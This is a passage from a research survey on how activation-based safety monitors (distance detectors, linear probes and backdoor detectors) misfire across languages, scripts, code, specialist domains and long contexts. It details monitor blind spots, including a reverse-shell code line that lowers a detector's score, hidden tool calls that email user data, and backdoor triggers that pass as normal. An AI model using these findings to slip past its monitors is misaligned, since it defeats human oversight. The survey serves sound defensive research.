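Translation errors don't seem to be the whole explanation. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) had native speakers correct machine translations of harmful questions and write culturally adapted versions. They then projected the prompts' activations onto a plane fitted to safe and harmful English prompts. In all four models tested, the Twi, Hausa and Amharic prompts generally formed their own compact clusters instead of overlapping with the harmful English ones. Swahili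 prompts did much the same in Mistral and Qwen2.5 but were more spread out in Llama.

In the same study, Oppong and colleagues compared how activations change between safe and harmful prompts in each language. In most combinations of model and language, less than 10% of the English change carried over, although about 27% did for Swahili in Llama. The guard model might therefore have flagged no harmless Swahili partly because it reacts weakly to anything in Swahili. MOOD has no harmful Swahili conversations, so it cannot show whether the guard model would flag them.

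### Why languages separate

Researchers usually isolate a language's effect on activations by comparing translations of the same texts. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) averages a layer's activations over all tokens in one language's texts, then subtracts a vector that represents the texts' shared content. The difference is a language vector, an estimate of how far that language shifts the activations.

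If a language adds a fixed vector r to every activation and changes nothing else, the average squared Mahalanobis distance rises by rᵀΣ⁻¹r. A rise that is small compared with ordinary distances can still put most inputs over a detector's threshold. For Gaussian activations with 4,096 numbers, the typical distance is 64, and 99% of reference inputs fall below 65.6. If the offset raised the typical distance to 67.2, 98.4% of inputs in that language would exceed that threshold.

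Real activations are messier, and typical distances in MOOD vary much more than this, so the offset there would have to be larger. Still, a detector can flag nearly every message in a language if the language shifts the whole distribution of distances by more than the distribution's normal spread.

The shifts are easy to find. In the European Parliament test from *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, at least 98% of the sentences were closest to the average for their own language at the first, middle and last layers, even though all three versions of each sentence meant the same thing. Two of the three languages, Spanish and Portuguese, are very similar.

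### Whether the middle layers would help

Many researchers believe that language models process different languages more similarly in their middle layers. If so, a detector that reads those layers might raise fewer false alarms than MOOD's, which reads the last layer.

There is good evidence that different languages share representations of meaning in a model's middle layers. In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise questions with false premises, such as one asking when Google released ChatGPT. Each probe was trained in one language and tested in others. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes transferred worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19, and transfer declined in the final layers.

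Said and Shock (2026) found an even sharper decline in Gemma 4 31B in *Geometric Representations of African Languages*. They trained a classifier to tell whether an English sentence was about a city, a language, a food or a landmark, then applied it to translations. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Language | Accuracy at layer 19 | Accuracy at the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | 71% | 32% |
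| Swahili | 61% | 28% |
| Amharic | 54% | 29% |
| Yoruba | 26% | 27% |

Texts with the same meaning in different languages can still have activations that are far apart. On a map where north–south position encodes meaning and east–west position encodes language, a probe that uses only the north–south position would work equally well in every language. A distance detector fitted only to English uses both positions, so it would flag Swahili text because its east–west position is far from that of English.

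Most of the evidence suggests that the east–west difference persists. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* also trained a classifier to distinguish about 200 languages. The classifier's average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision and recall, was 0.91 at the first layer and never fell below 0.88. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) reports that in the larger Llama-3.1-8B, language vectors grow less alike through the network and differ most in layers 22 to 32, the last third. Neurons that respond mainly to particular languages are concentrated in layers 24 to 28, but a classifier can identify the language more than 99% of the time from layer 14 onward.

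How much languages seem to share the middle layers also depends on the method. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared two methods on up to 12 models. The first converts intermediate activations directly into words, which are often English. The second fits one Gaussian per language at each layer and finds which one an activation fits best. Between halfway and three-quarters of the way through Llama 3.1, the first method still gave a strong English signal, while the second already favoured the language of the prompt.

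The Gaussian method resembles a Mahalanobis detector more closely than the word-based method does, so a finding that a model "thinks in English" in its middle layers is weak evidence that such a detector would accept Swahili there. But Bayazit and colleagues also found that the Gaussian method showed languages mixing at earlier layers than the word-based method did, so some layers may well suit the detector better than others. Moving the detector away from the last layer would probably reduce false alarms, but I would be surprised if it eliminated them.

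### Low-resource languages

Some other African languages may be harder for detectors than Swahili. Of the nine that Said and Shock tested, Swahili had the highest classifier accuracy at layer 19, and its activations there also matched the English ones most closely after being rotated to align with them. Igbo, Wolof and Yoruba did considerably worse on both measures. MOOD used an older and smaller Gemma model, so the ranking may not carry over, but there is little reason to expect a detector that flags nearly all Swahili to flag Yoruba less often.

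The evidence is mixed on whether languages the model has seen less text in lie further from English. At layer 19, the classifier reached 51% on Quechua, a low-resource language of South America, and 55% on Finnish, which has far more text online. Said and Shock do not attribute their ranking to training data, because translation quality and tokenization also differ between languages.

*How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* finds that a language gets a clearer direction of its own when the training data contains enough of it. A detector with an English reference set could therefore score text in a well-represented language as highly anomalous, even if the model handles that language easily.

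Meaning also carries over better to some languages than to others. Xiao and colleagues found that even at the best layer, probe accuracy fell from 89% in English to 79% in Khmer. Shifting one language's average activations to match another's improved transfer, which suggests that much of the difference is a constant offset. A more flexible linear mapping closed most of the remaining gap, so the activations also differ in other ways.

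### Mixed languages and scripts

Many people switch languages within a sentence, or write their language in Latin letters because they are easier to type. A limited search of arXiv found no test of a distance-based detector on such text. The nearest evidence comes from studies of activations and probes.

When a message mixes languages, its activations probably fall between those languages' clusters. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* collected 70 sentences that are valid in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana". In most layers, their activations lay between the Spanish and Portuguese clusters. Adding an unambiguous sentence before an ambiguous one moved the ambiguous sentence's activations towards the language of the added sentence, even when that language was French. A Swahili greeting could therefore affect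 how a model represents the English request that follows.

The false positive rate may not fall in proportion to the amount of Swahili. In the Gaussian example above, halving the offset cuts its contribution to the squared distance to a quarter, and the share of inputs over the threshold drops from 98.4% to about one in eight. For a detector that uses only the last token, the order of the languages might also affect the rate.

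Script affects a model's activations separately from language. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) compared the same Hindi and Arabic sentences in their native scripts and in Latin letters. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe could barely distinguish the two scripts in the early layers but did so almost perfectly in the later ones. Non-Latin scripts appeared to occupy compact regions of activation space, while Latin script was spread more broadly.

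A detector fitted only to English would probably still flag Hindi written in Latin letters. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) indicates that romanised text forms a group separate from both native-script text and English. The separation persists in Gemma-2-9B, the base model in MOOD's Swahili test. *RomanLens* (2025) reports that models encode concepts similarly in native and romanised text. The two findings are compatible because text in two scripts, like text in two languages, can share meaning and still lie far apart.

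Adding Hindi in Devanagari script to the reference set may therefore not stop false alarms on romanised Hindi. Someone would have to test the detector on each separately.

The closest test on text that mixes languages within a sentence used probes. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, Singh (2026) trained probes on English or Hindi to recognise when a model's answer was wrong, then tested them on synthetic text that kept Hindi grammar but replaced up to about 40% of the nouns, verbs and other content words with English ones. The AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.99 across three models, and the probes trained on Hindi always did better than those trained on English.

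These results are encouraging for probes, but Mistral answered fewer than 1% of the mixed-language questions correctly, so its AUROC is based on only a few correct answers. Singh also doesn't report the false positive rate at a fixed threshold, which can't be calculated from AUROC. For example, suppose correct English answers score between 1 and 3, wrong ones score between 4 and 6, and the threshold is 3.5. If mixing languages adds 4 to every score, the AUROC is still 1.0, but every correct mixed-language answer is flagged.

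## Source code and specialist subjects

Source code sets off distance-based detectors less reliably than Swahili does. One detector has to be recalibrated before it can handle questions about code, while another flagged under 2% of the coding conversations in its test, even though they contained insecure code. There are very few direct measurements for medicine, law and mathematics.

### Calibrating on the wrong domain

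Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting needs clean examples from the domain where it will run, because calibrating it on general instructions did not work for email or questions about code. Min and colleagues give no false positive rate for that mismatch, so the failure could be false alarms or missed attacks. Clean emails will score too high if emails shift the average activations, and an attack on an email may fall within the normal range if general instructions vary more widely than emails do.

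Code can't be the whole problem, because the failure also occurs on emails, which are in plain English. Both kinds of prompt pair a document or program with a question about it, and that format may matter as much as the subject.

Min and colleagues used models without backdoors and calibrated separately on emails and coding questions. They took 100 of each from BIPIA, a benchmark of prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker hides in material the model has to process. In each domain, they calibrated on 80 examples and tested on the other 20, rotating until every example had been tested. Each example also had two attacked versions, one with an English instruction added and one with malicious code added.

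| Model | Clean emails flagged | Clean coding questions flagged | Malicious code flagged in emails | Malicious code flagged in coding questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15% | 17% | 100% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14% | 13% | 100% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 14% | 14% | 100% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 19% | 100% | 100% |

All eight false positive rates exceed the 10% target. They average about 16% for coding questions and 14.5% for emails, a difference that chance could easily produce with 100 clean examples per domain. Both averages are close to the rates for ordinary instructions in the backdoor tests. So when the reference set includes code, the detector flags harmless code only slightly more often than other harmless text.

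### Code where it doesn't belong

The detector caught every piece of malicious code in emails, but on Llama it missed more than half of the pieces in coding questions. Min and colleagues attribute this to contrast, because code stands out less among other code than in an email. On Llama, an alarm multiplies the odds of a code injection by 6.7 (100/15) for an email but only 2.5 (43/17) for a coding question.

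In one example, a question about a Python error scored 4.24 on Llama, below the detector's threshold of 5.57. Adding a line of code that opens a command shell to a remote machine lowered the score to 3.65, so the detector did not flag it. Adding a harmless instruction to reply in a Caesar cipher raised the score to 16.47.

The layers that reacted also fit the contrast explanation. On Llama, malicious code had its largest effect at layers 7 to 9 when it appeared in emails, and at layers 14, 15 and 27 when it appeared in coding questions. In the other three models, the largest effects were also in deeper layers, on average, when the surrounding text was code. Perhaps early layers represent that code is out of place, and only later layers represent what the code would do.

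Contrast can't explain every detection, though. The detector also caught all the English instructions, in emails as well as coding questions, and an English sentence doesn't stand out in an email. Many of those instructions told the model to ignore the user's question and do something else, so the detector may have been reacting to the change of task or to the stock phrases that introduced it.

The comparison leaves out emails with harmless code, such as one from an office worker who has pasted in an error message and a few lines of a script. If the detector flagged those emails nearly as often as the malicious ones, its perfect score would have little to do with malice. I expect a detector calibrated on emails without code to raise many false alarms of this kind.

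### Did the attacks score higher because they were longer?

Injecting an instruction makes a prompt longer, and length alone might raise its score. To check this on the English instructions, Min and colleagues compared how much longer each attacked prompt was than its clean counterpart with how much higher it scored. If extra length were raising the scores, longer instructions should have produced larger increases.

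Longer texts produced smaller scores for all four models in both domains, with correlations between length and score ranging from −0.17 to −0.67. Adjusting for length also made the effect of the injections stronger. The average increase in score, divided by the standard deviation of the increases, was between 1.4 and 3.1 before the adjustment and between 3.5 and 8.6 after it.

Length can mislead a detector. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors that look for signs that an attacker has taken over an AI agent. In one detector, two features that measured the length of the agent's observations came within 0.053 AUROC of the full feature set. Even the harmless steps of attacked runs were short, which suggests that the detector had partly learned a quirk of how the data were generated.

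The check on the fingerprinting detector rules out a steady rise in score with each added word, but not a fixed jump from adding anything at all, because every attacked prompt was longer than its clean version. The check didn't cover the malicious code.

### The code that MOOD's monitor let through

MOOD, the benchmark behind the Swahili result, includes three test sets with code or code-like text. In the first, a user asks for help with a program and the assistant writes code with a security hole, such as a web page that lets visitors tamper with its database. The other two involve function calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate software tools. In one, the assistant typically claims that a failed call succeeded. In the other, it makes calls that it conceals from the user, such as emailing the user's data to somebody else before answering whether 17 is prime.

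Feng and colleagues found that their monitors based on Gemma 2 9B missed nearly all of these:

| Test set | Guard model alone | Guard model + Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Function calls, missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Function calls, hidden use | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Harmless Swahili | 0.0% | 98.4% |

The first three rows show recall, since an alarm on these conversations would have been correct, but they also provide evidence about false alarms. If code were as far from the reference set as Swahili, and the monitor treated it the same way, it would have flagged nearly all the insecure code simply for being code. Instead it flagged 1.8%, barely more than the 1% of familiar safe conversations that the threshold is set to flag. With the other five base models, it flagged between 0.1% and 3.2% of the insecure code.

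The reference set may, however, have contained some code. Feng and colleagues audited their training data for insecure code and found almost none, but the audit would not have counted ordinary, secure code. Just 20 Swahili conversations removed most of the false alarms on Swahili, so a few dozen harmless coding questions among tens of thousands of conversations could have had a similar effect. The same doubt applies to the function-calling sets, because an illustration of the benchmark describes training data in which function calls always succeed and carry the label "safe".

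### Why the monitor may have missed it

Feng and colleagues suggest that a model's activations can "collapse distinctions" that don't matter for its training. The difference between code and prose doesn't help a guard model tell safe conversations from unsafe ones, so the final layer may not preserve it.

This is plausible, but two results from the same benchmark fit it poorly. The difference between English and Swahili doesn't help with the task either, yet the detector reacted to it strongly. If fine-tuning had erased the difference between code and prose, a monitor using the original pretrained model should have detected code better. But when Feng and colleagues computed the distance from the pretrained model's activations, the monitor flagged 0.0% of the insecure code in all three versions they tried.

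The weighting of the two scores offers another explanation. Take the invented case from the Swahili discussion, with λ = 0.1 and an alarm threshold of 4, and suppose that a coding conversation is exactly as far from the reference set as a Swahili one:

| Conversation | Guard score | Distance | Combined score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless Swahili | −5 | 120 | −5 + 12 = 7 | Yes |
| Insecure code | −9 | 120 | −9 + 12 = 3 | No |

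The code is not flagged because the guard model classifies it as safe with higher confidence. Low recall on code could therefore mean that the code is close to the reference set, or that it is far away but the guard model's confidence outweighs the distance. The weighting also makes the pretrained comparison harder to interpret, because a version with a smaller λ would flag less code regardless of the distances.

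In the activation plot for the 32-billion-parameter classifier, insecure code lay well away from the line that familiar conversations follow, yet the monitor built on that classifier flagged only 3.2% of it. It seems more likely that the distance had too little influence on the combined score than that it collapsed completely, but a two-dimensional plot isn't enough to tell. Scoring harmless code with the distance alone would be, but MOOD has no harmless coding set, and Feng and colleagues report only combined scores.

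Which explanation is correct matters to an operator who uses a distance detector without a guard model. If the code really is close to the reference set, that detector should not flag it either. If the guard model is overriding the distance score, the detector could flag nearly all of the code.

### Medicine, law and mathematics

No work published in 2025 or 2026 seems to report how often a distance-based activation detector flags harmless medical, legal or mathematical text. The closest results suggest that specialist text can score high. In translation tests by Darrin and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance flagged most sentences from unfamiliar domains. Balachandran's detector usually gave scientific documents higher scores than normal inputs.

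*PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests another kind of detector, classifiers that look for injections in a prompt's text, on 250 harmless and 250 attacked examples each from medicine, law, finance and code. For a classifier built on DistilBERT, a small language model, legal text raised the false positive rate but left recall almost perfect. On code, false positives stayed rare but recall fell to 43.5%. This is close to the fingerprinting detector's 43% on Llama, although the two methods have little in common.

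The detectors of hijacked agents also raised false alarms and missed hijackings. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* reports that one detector, with its threshold set on the training domains, had a false positive rate of 0.1% in those domains. In domains left out of its training, the rate rose to 4.6% for medicine, 4.9% for coding and 10.6% for web tasks. In banking, its recall fell to 34.5%. Harmless inputs in medicine, coding and web tasks scored higher overall than those in the training domains, so the threshold was too low.

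Wen and colleagues found a similar drift in a detector that doesn't read activations. Many services speed up a large model by having a small one propose the next few tokens, which the large model then accepts or rejects. If the small model is clean, an active backdoor makes the large one reject more proposals, so the detector checks for a drop in the acceptance rate. On clean inputs, the average rate ranged from about 68% for news summaries to 83% for mathematics problems. A threshold calibrated on mathematics would therefore flag too many summaries.

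Within each domain, the detector still separated triggered inputs from clean ones, with an AUROC of 1.00 for mathematics, 0.98 for chat, 0.97 for code and 0.87 for summaries. Summaries of ordinary English news were the hardest because a summary can continue in many reasonable ways, and the two models often predict different continuations. How specialised a subject seems to a person is therefore a poor guide to its anomaly score. Wen and colleagues recommend keeping the detector and recalibrating its threshold on representative traffic.

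The best evidence that specialist subjects needn't cause false alarms comes from Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*. Their detector does read activations, but only along selected directions. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the original model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model, which may contain a backdoor.
2. In each layer, find the 40 directions that account for the largest changes.
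3. Run ordinary conversations through the model and record the lowest and highest alignment of the activations with each direction.
4. Flag any input that falls outside one of these ranges, and widen the range to include it.

The last step makes false alarms rarer over time. If all inputs come from the same source, the *n*th input has about a 1/*n* chance of setting a new maximum along any one direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With *t* directions, the false positive rate is at most about 2*t*/*n*. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls to 1% after about 256,000 inputs.

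The bound doesn't cover specialist questions if the calibration conversations came from a different source. Zhong and Raghunathan calibrated their detector on two large collections of chatbot conversations and tested it on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects that include law, medicine and mathematics. Across nine backdoor setups, the detector flagged between 0.07% and 0.39% of the questions, compared with between 0.20% and 0.70% of the calibration conversations.

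Two features of the design could explain this. The detector ignores movement in directions that fine-tuning barely changed, which probably include much of what distinguishes a law question from small talk. The calibration conversations were also very diverse and may well have included exam questions. The experiment doesn't separate their effects. Unlike a distance detector, the method also needs a copy of the original model.

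In eight of the nine setups, the detector caught at least 93% of triggered inputs by the time the model had finished its reply. In the ninth, it caught only 67% by then and 27% before the reply began. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", being common in the calibration conversations. Detection was much better when they repeated the experiment with different trigger words. Broad calibration may have helped the detector accept questions about law and medicine, but in this setup it also seems to have made a trigger look normal.

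## Trained probes, other languages and long contexts

Zhong and Raghunathan's detector uses only the directions that fine-tuning changed most, while a linear probe uses a single direction. A change of language or subject may therefore barely affect the probe's score, but a shift in activations along that direction can cause false alarms or missed detections.

### One direction out of thousands

A linear probe gives an activation vector x the score

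s(x) = w · x + b

and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. The weights w and the constant b come from training on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests.

Take again a language that adds the same vector r to every activation. We can split r into a part along w and a part at right angles to it, r⊥:

r = [(w · r) / (w · w)] w + r⊥

Because w · r⊥ = 0, the new score is s(x) + w · r. As Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the part of r at right angles to w doesn't affect the score, however large it is. The part along w shifts every score by the same amount.

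The Mahalanobis distance counts both parts. If r pointed in a random direction in 4,096-dimensional space, on average 1/4,096 of its squared length would lie along w. Real language offsets aren't random, though, and some may line up with w.

Tsatsos's own experiment changed the model instead of the language. He trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, then applied them unchanged to two later models developed from each. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.027 on the prompt set used for training. In the four models trained on a stronger model's reasoning, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation between safe and unsafe scores, compared with the 82% to 86% predicted from the rotation alone. We would expect this difference if part of the rotation was at right angles to w.

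### Same AUROC, different alarms

Suppose that a probe's scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. In English, harmless inputs average 0 and harmful ones average 3, and a threshold of 2.33 gives a false positive rate of 1%. One new language raises every score by 2, and another lowers every score by 2:

| Language | Harmless average | Harmful average | AUROC | False positive rate | Recall |
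|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 3 | 0.98 | 1% | 75% |
| Scores raised by 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.98 | 37% | 99.6% |
| Scores lowered by 2 | −2 | 1 | 0.98 | almost 0% | 9% |

As in the earlier example of mixed Hindi and English, the AUROC within each language stays the same. At the old threshold, the probe flags more than a third of harmless inputs in one language and misses nine-tenths of harmful inputs in the other. A distance detector fitted to English would rarely miss harmful inputs in another language, because an unfamiliar language usually increases the distance.

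Even in the original language, a probe with a high AUROC can perform poorly at a strict threshold. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to detect "high-stakes" interactions, in which a wrong answer could cause real harm. Their best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, but at a false positive rate of 1% they caught only about 43% of high-stakes cases. Llama-70B itself, prompted to make the same judgement, caught about 55%.

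Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a larger gap on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the output of an AI agent's tools. The probes had to predict whether the agent would follow those instructions. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced false alarm rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. Another probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of the 38 successful attacks at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Its AUROC came from comparing single attempts, whereas the threshold had to allow for ten attempts at each task, any of which could set off a false alarm.

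### Probes in other languages

The high-stakes probes seem to transfer well to Indonesian. In early 2026, Wiryadi translated their test sets and ran similar probes on two smaller models without retraining:

| Model | Mean AUROC in English | Mean AUROC in Indonesian |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9046 | 0.8957 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.8972 | 0.8873 |

The losses are about 1%, compared with 6% to 13% when the probes moved from synthetic training examples to more realistic conversations in English. On Llama, features loosely related to technical infrastructure and finance were more common in the probe's errors than in its correct answers. For these probes, subject and style may therefore matter more than language. But the comparison doesn't include a false positive rate at a fixed threshold, and these AUROCs would not change if all the Indonesian scores shifted by the same amount.

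In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) built a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in 23 languages. The AUROC was above 0.85 for most languages. But in low-resource languages such as Swahili and Yoruba, the scores of harmful prompts shifted downwards in all three models tested, so a threshold set on high-resource languages would miss more harmful prompts in those languages. One or two harmful and harmless examples in the new language were often enough to choose a better threshold.

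Reward models, which grade a model's responses, have a similar problem, and *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) treats it as a constant offset for each language. Subtracting the offset is mathematically the same as giving each language its own threshold.

A new threshold helps only if the probe still ranks inputs correctly, and that depends on which harmless inputs we compare with the harmful ones. Aziz and colleagues used prompts that were clearly harmless. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained probes in English and tested them in nine other languages, first with clearly harmless prompts and then with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. These are some of the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B:

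| Language | Clearly harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

In Amharic, the probe barely distinguished harmful prompts from the harmless ones that resembled them. Poor translation probably doesn't fully explain this. The Telugu and Vietnamese translations were about equally good, judging by how closely they matched the originals when translated back into English, but the AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese.

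The figures for French and other high-resource languages probably overstate the probe's performance. The test prompts were translations of the training prompts, and a probe with 3,584 weights can easily fit 450 prompts individually. A good score in French may partly reflect the similarity between a prompt's French and English activations rather than an ability to detect harm in new French requests.

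### When the ranking fails too

In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (EACL 2026), Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues tested small classifiers that use a model's internal signals to predict whether its answer is false. They ran the tests in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu.

The detectors worked fairly well in languages where the models themselves did badly. On questions about capital cities, the models' accuracy was on average 64% lower in Bengali than in English, but the AUROC for a detector trained and tested in the same language was only 6% lower.

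Training on English alone had a much larger effect. Across the five tasks, the average AUROC of detectors that use attention scores was between 9% and 38% lower in other languages than in English. On Urdu questions about capitals, the AUROC averaged 0.70 after training on Urdu, 0.67 after training on all five languages, and about 0.52 after training on English. The last figure is almost chance, so no threshold would make the English-trained detector useful on those questions.

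*Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) reports a much smaller loss for a related task, predicting before a model starts to answer whether it will succeed. A probe trained in English had an average AUROC of 0.729 in nine other languages, 2.9 percentage points below probes trained in each language. Spreading the same 2,100 training prompts over ten languages raised the average to 0.741.

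The choice of layer may explain some of the difference. Datta and colleagues read the final layer, while the success probe read layer 23 of 36 in Qwen3-4B, and Wiryadi's probes read layer 12 of 32 and layer 32 of 48. Said and Shock found that a classifier trained on English transferred much better at a middle layer than at the last. But the tasks also differ, and none of these studies varied only the layer.

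### Long contexts

Long inputs create a different problem because the probe has to combine its scores for every token into one. A method of combining them that works for a short question may not work for an entire software project.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts processed by Gemini 2.5 Flash. To test the probes on long prompts, they surrounded harmless coding questions with enough code to make the prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, and inserted harmful requests into similar material.

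| How the probe combines token scores | False alarms on short prompts | False alarms on long prompts | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| Highest single tokens, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
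| Highest average over ten adjacent tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

Averaging scores over all tokens dilutes an attack in a long prompt. If 50 tokens score 10 each and the rest score 0, the average is 1 in a 500-token prompt but about 0.0006 in a 900,000-token prompt.

Taking the highest token score avoids dilution, but gives longer harmless text more chances to set off an alarm. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a 500-token prompt causes a false alarm about 0.05% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. Gao's calculation for repeated attempts works the same way. Ten independent attempts, each with a 5% false alarm rate, give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

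The probe takes a weighted average within every window of ten adjacent tokens and uses the highest result, so a single odd token usually has less influence but a short harmful passage still stands out. This method performed nearly as well as training on long prompts, which made training 22 times as expensive. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, found another design that had a 1.7% false alarm rate on long prompts and missed 4.8% of long attacks.

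The best way to combine scores also depends on what the probe detects. McKenzie and colleagues got worse results from methods that focus on a few tokens, perhaps because judging the stakes of a conversation requires more of its context. A request to attack a server, by contrast, can be recognisable from one sentence.

Even the ten-token probe produced false positives more often on cybersecurity topics than on long contexts. It flagged 6.7% of short harmless questions about cybersecurity and 11.5% of longer harmless conversations about it, but only 1.2% of ordinary coding questions placed among hundreds of thousands of tokens.

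### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

Probes add little compute because they use activations the model has already computed. A service can therefore run a probe on every input and use a language model to classify only those with intermediate scores. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds, using the probe alone for scores outside them and the language model for scores in between.

Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, on a measure that counted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. A combination of the two could also beat Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges overlap for many of the systems compared. McKenzie and colleagues also found that a probe and a language model worked better together than either did alone. This held even when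 the language model was worse than the probe, which suggests that the two made different mistakes.

The second opinion helps only if the probe's mistakes fall in the middle range. If the language model judged every message scoring between 1.5 and 4 in the invented example, it would review about 7% of harmless English messages. In the language that raises scores by 2, it would review 67% of harmless messages, and the probe would flag another 2% without consulting it. The service would have far fewer false alarms if the language model judged well, but would pay for many more reviews.

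Missed attacks are harder to fix this way. In the language that lowers scores by 2, 69% of harmful messages score below 1.5 and so never reach the language model, compared with 7% in English.

### Probes that respond to wording

Training a probe gives weight to anything that distinguishes the harmful examples from the harmless ones. If only the harmful examples contain violent words, the probe can succeed in training by detecting those words.

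*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes trained to detect harmful prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on prompts from the same sources as the training data. But a simple classifier that counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate, which suggests that the task required little understanding of harm.

They then asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its structure, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of the resulting harmless prompts. After GPT-4o also rephrased these prompts, the probes flagged at most 17%. The probes had learned the typical phrasing of harmful requests as well as the alarming words. They flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain such words, like one about how to kill a Python process.

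McKenzie and colleagues tried to prevent this problem by training a classifier on word counts and removing the examples it could label most confidently. This reduced the influence of words such as "emergency", but their probe still classified "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" as high-stakes. Jokes about serious subjects lowered the probe's score.

Tsatsos got better results with XSTest, a set of prompts in which harmless and harmful questions use the same alarming words. When he trained probes on some types of question and tested them on other types, they had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that saw only the text. The probes must have used more than the words.

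The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20 on OR-Bench, a collection written by other people. At their default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Even after training on carefully matched questions, they still tended to classify prompts as harmful because they sounded harmful.

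### Moving false alarms from one group to another

Probe thresholds also carry over poorly from one set of prompts to another. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest. The same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of those in OR-Bench, because they received lower scores.

The same thing can happen between two kinds of harmless prompt. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested probes on 15 models with:

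- ordinary instructions in which one or two words had become violent or criminal, such as a request for a plan to "assassinate procrastination"
- harmless requests disguised as jailbreaks, such as a question about Stephen Hawking's work inside a fake system upgrade for a "privileged AI".

They compared each probe with the model's own refusals, and set the threshold so that the probe flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. The linear probe had learned from 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples and read the last token of the user's instruction. These are the typical differences in recall:

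| Harmless prompts used to set the threshold | Recall compared with the model's refusals |
|---|---|
| Violent-sounding instructions only | 47 points higher |
| Jailbreak-style requests only | 8 points lower |
| Both kinds | 2 points lower |

With the first threshold, the probe flags 59% of the harmless jailbreak-style requests, while the models refuse only 4% of them. Otherwise, the probe looks far better than the models' refusals.

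The training data probably explain this result. Most of the harmless examples came from collections of requests that sound harmful, so the probe learned to give low scores to violent-sounding instructions. Harmful prompts easily exceed a threshold set just above those scores, but so do harmless jailbreak-style requests, which the probe had not learned to score as low. If Mishra and colleagues had reported false alarms only on violent-sounding instructions, the probe would have seemed to solve the problem.

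An operator therefore needs enough harmless examples of each important kind. Gao gives a minimum for certifying a threshold with confidence 1 − δ, assuming independent examples from the traffic that the probe will meet:

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

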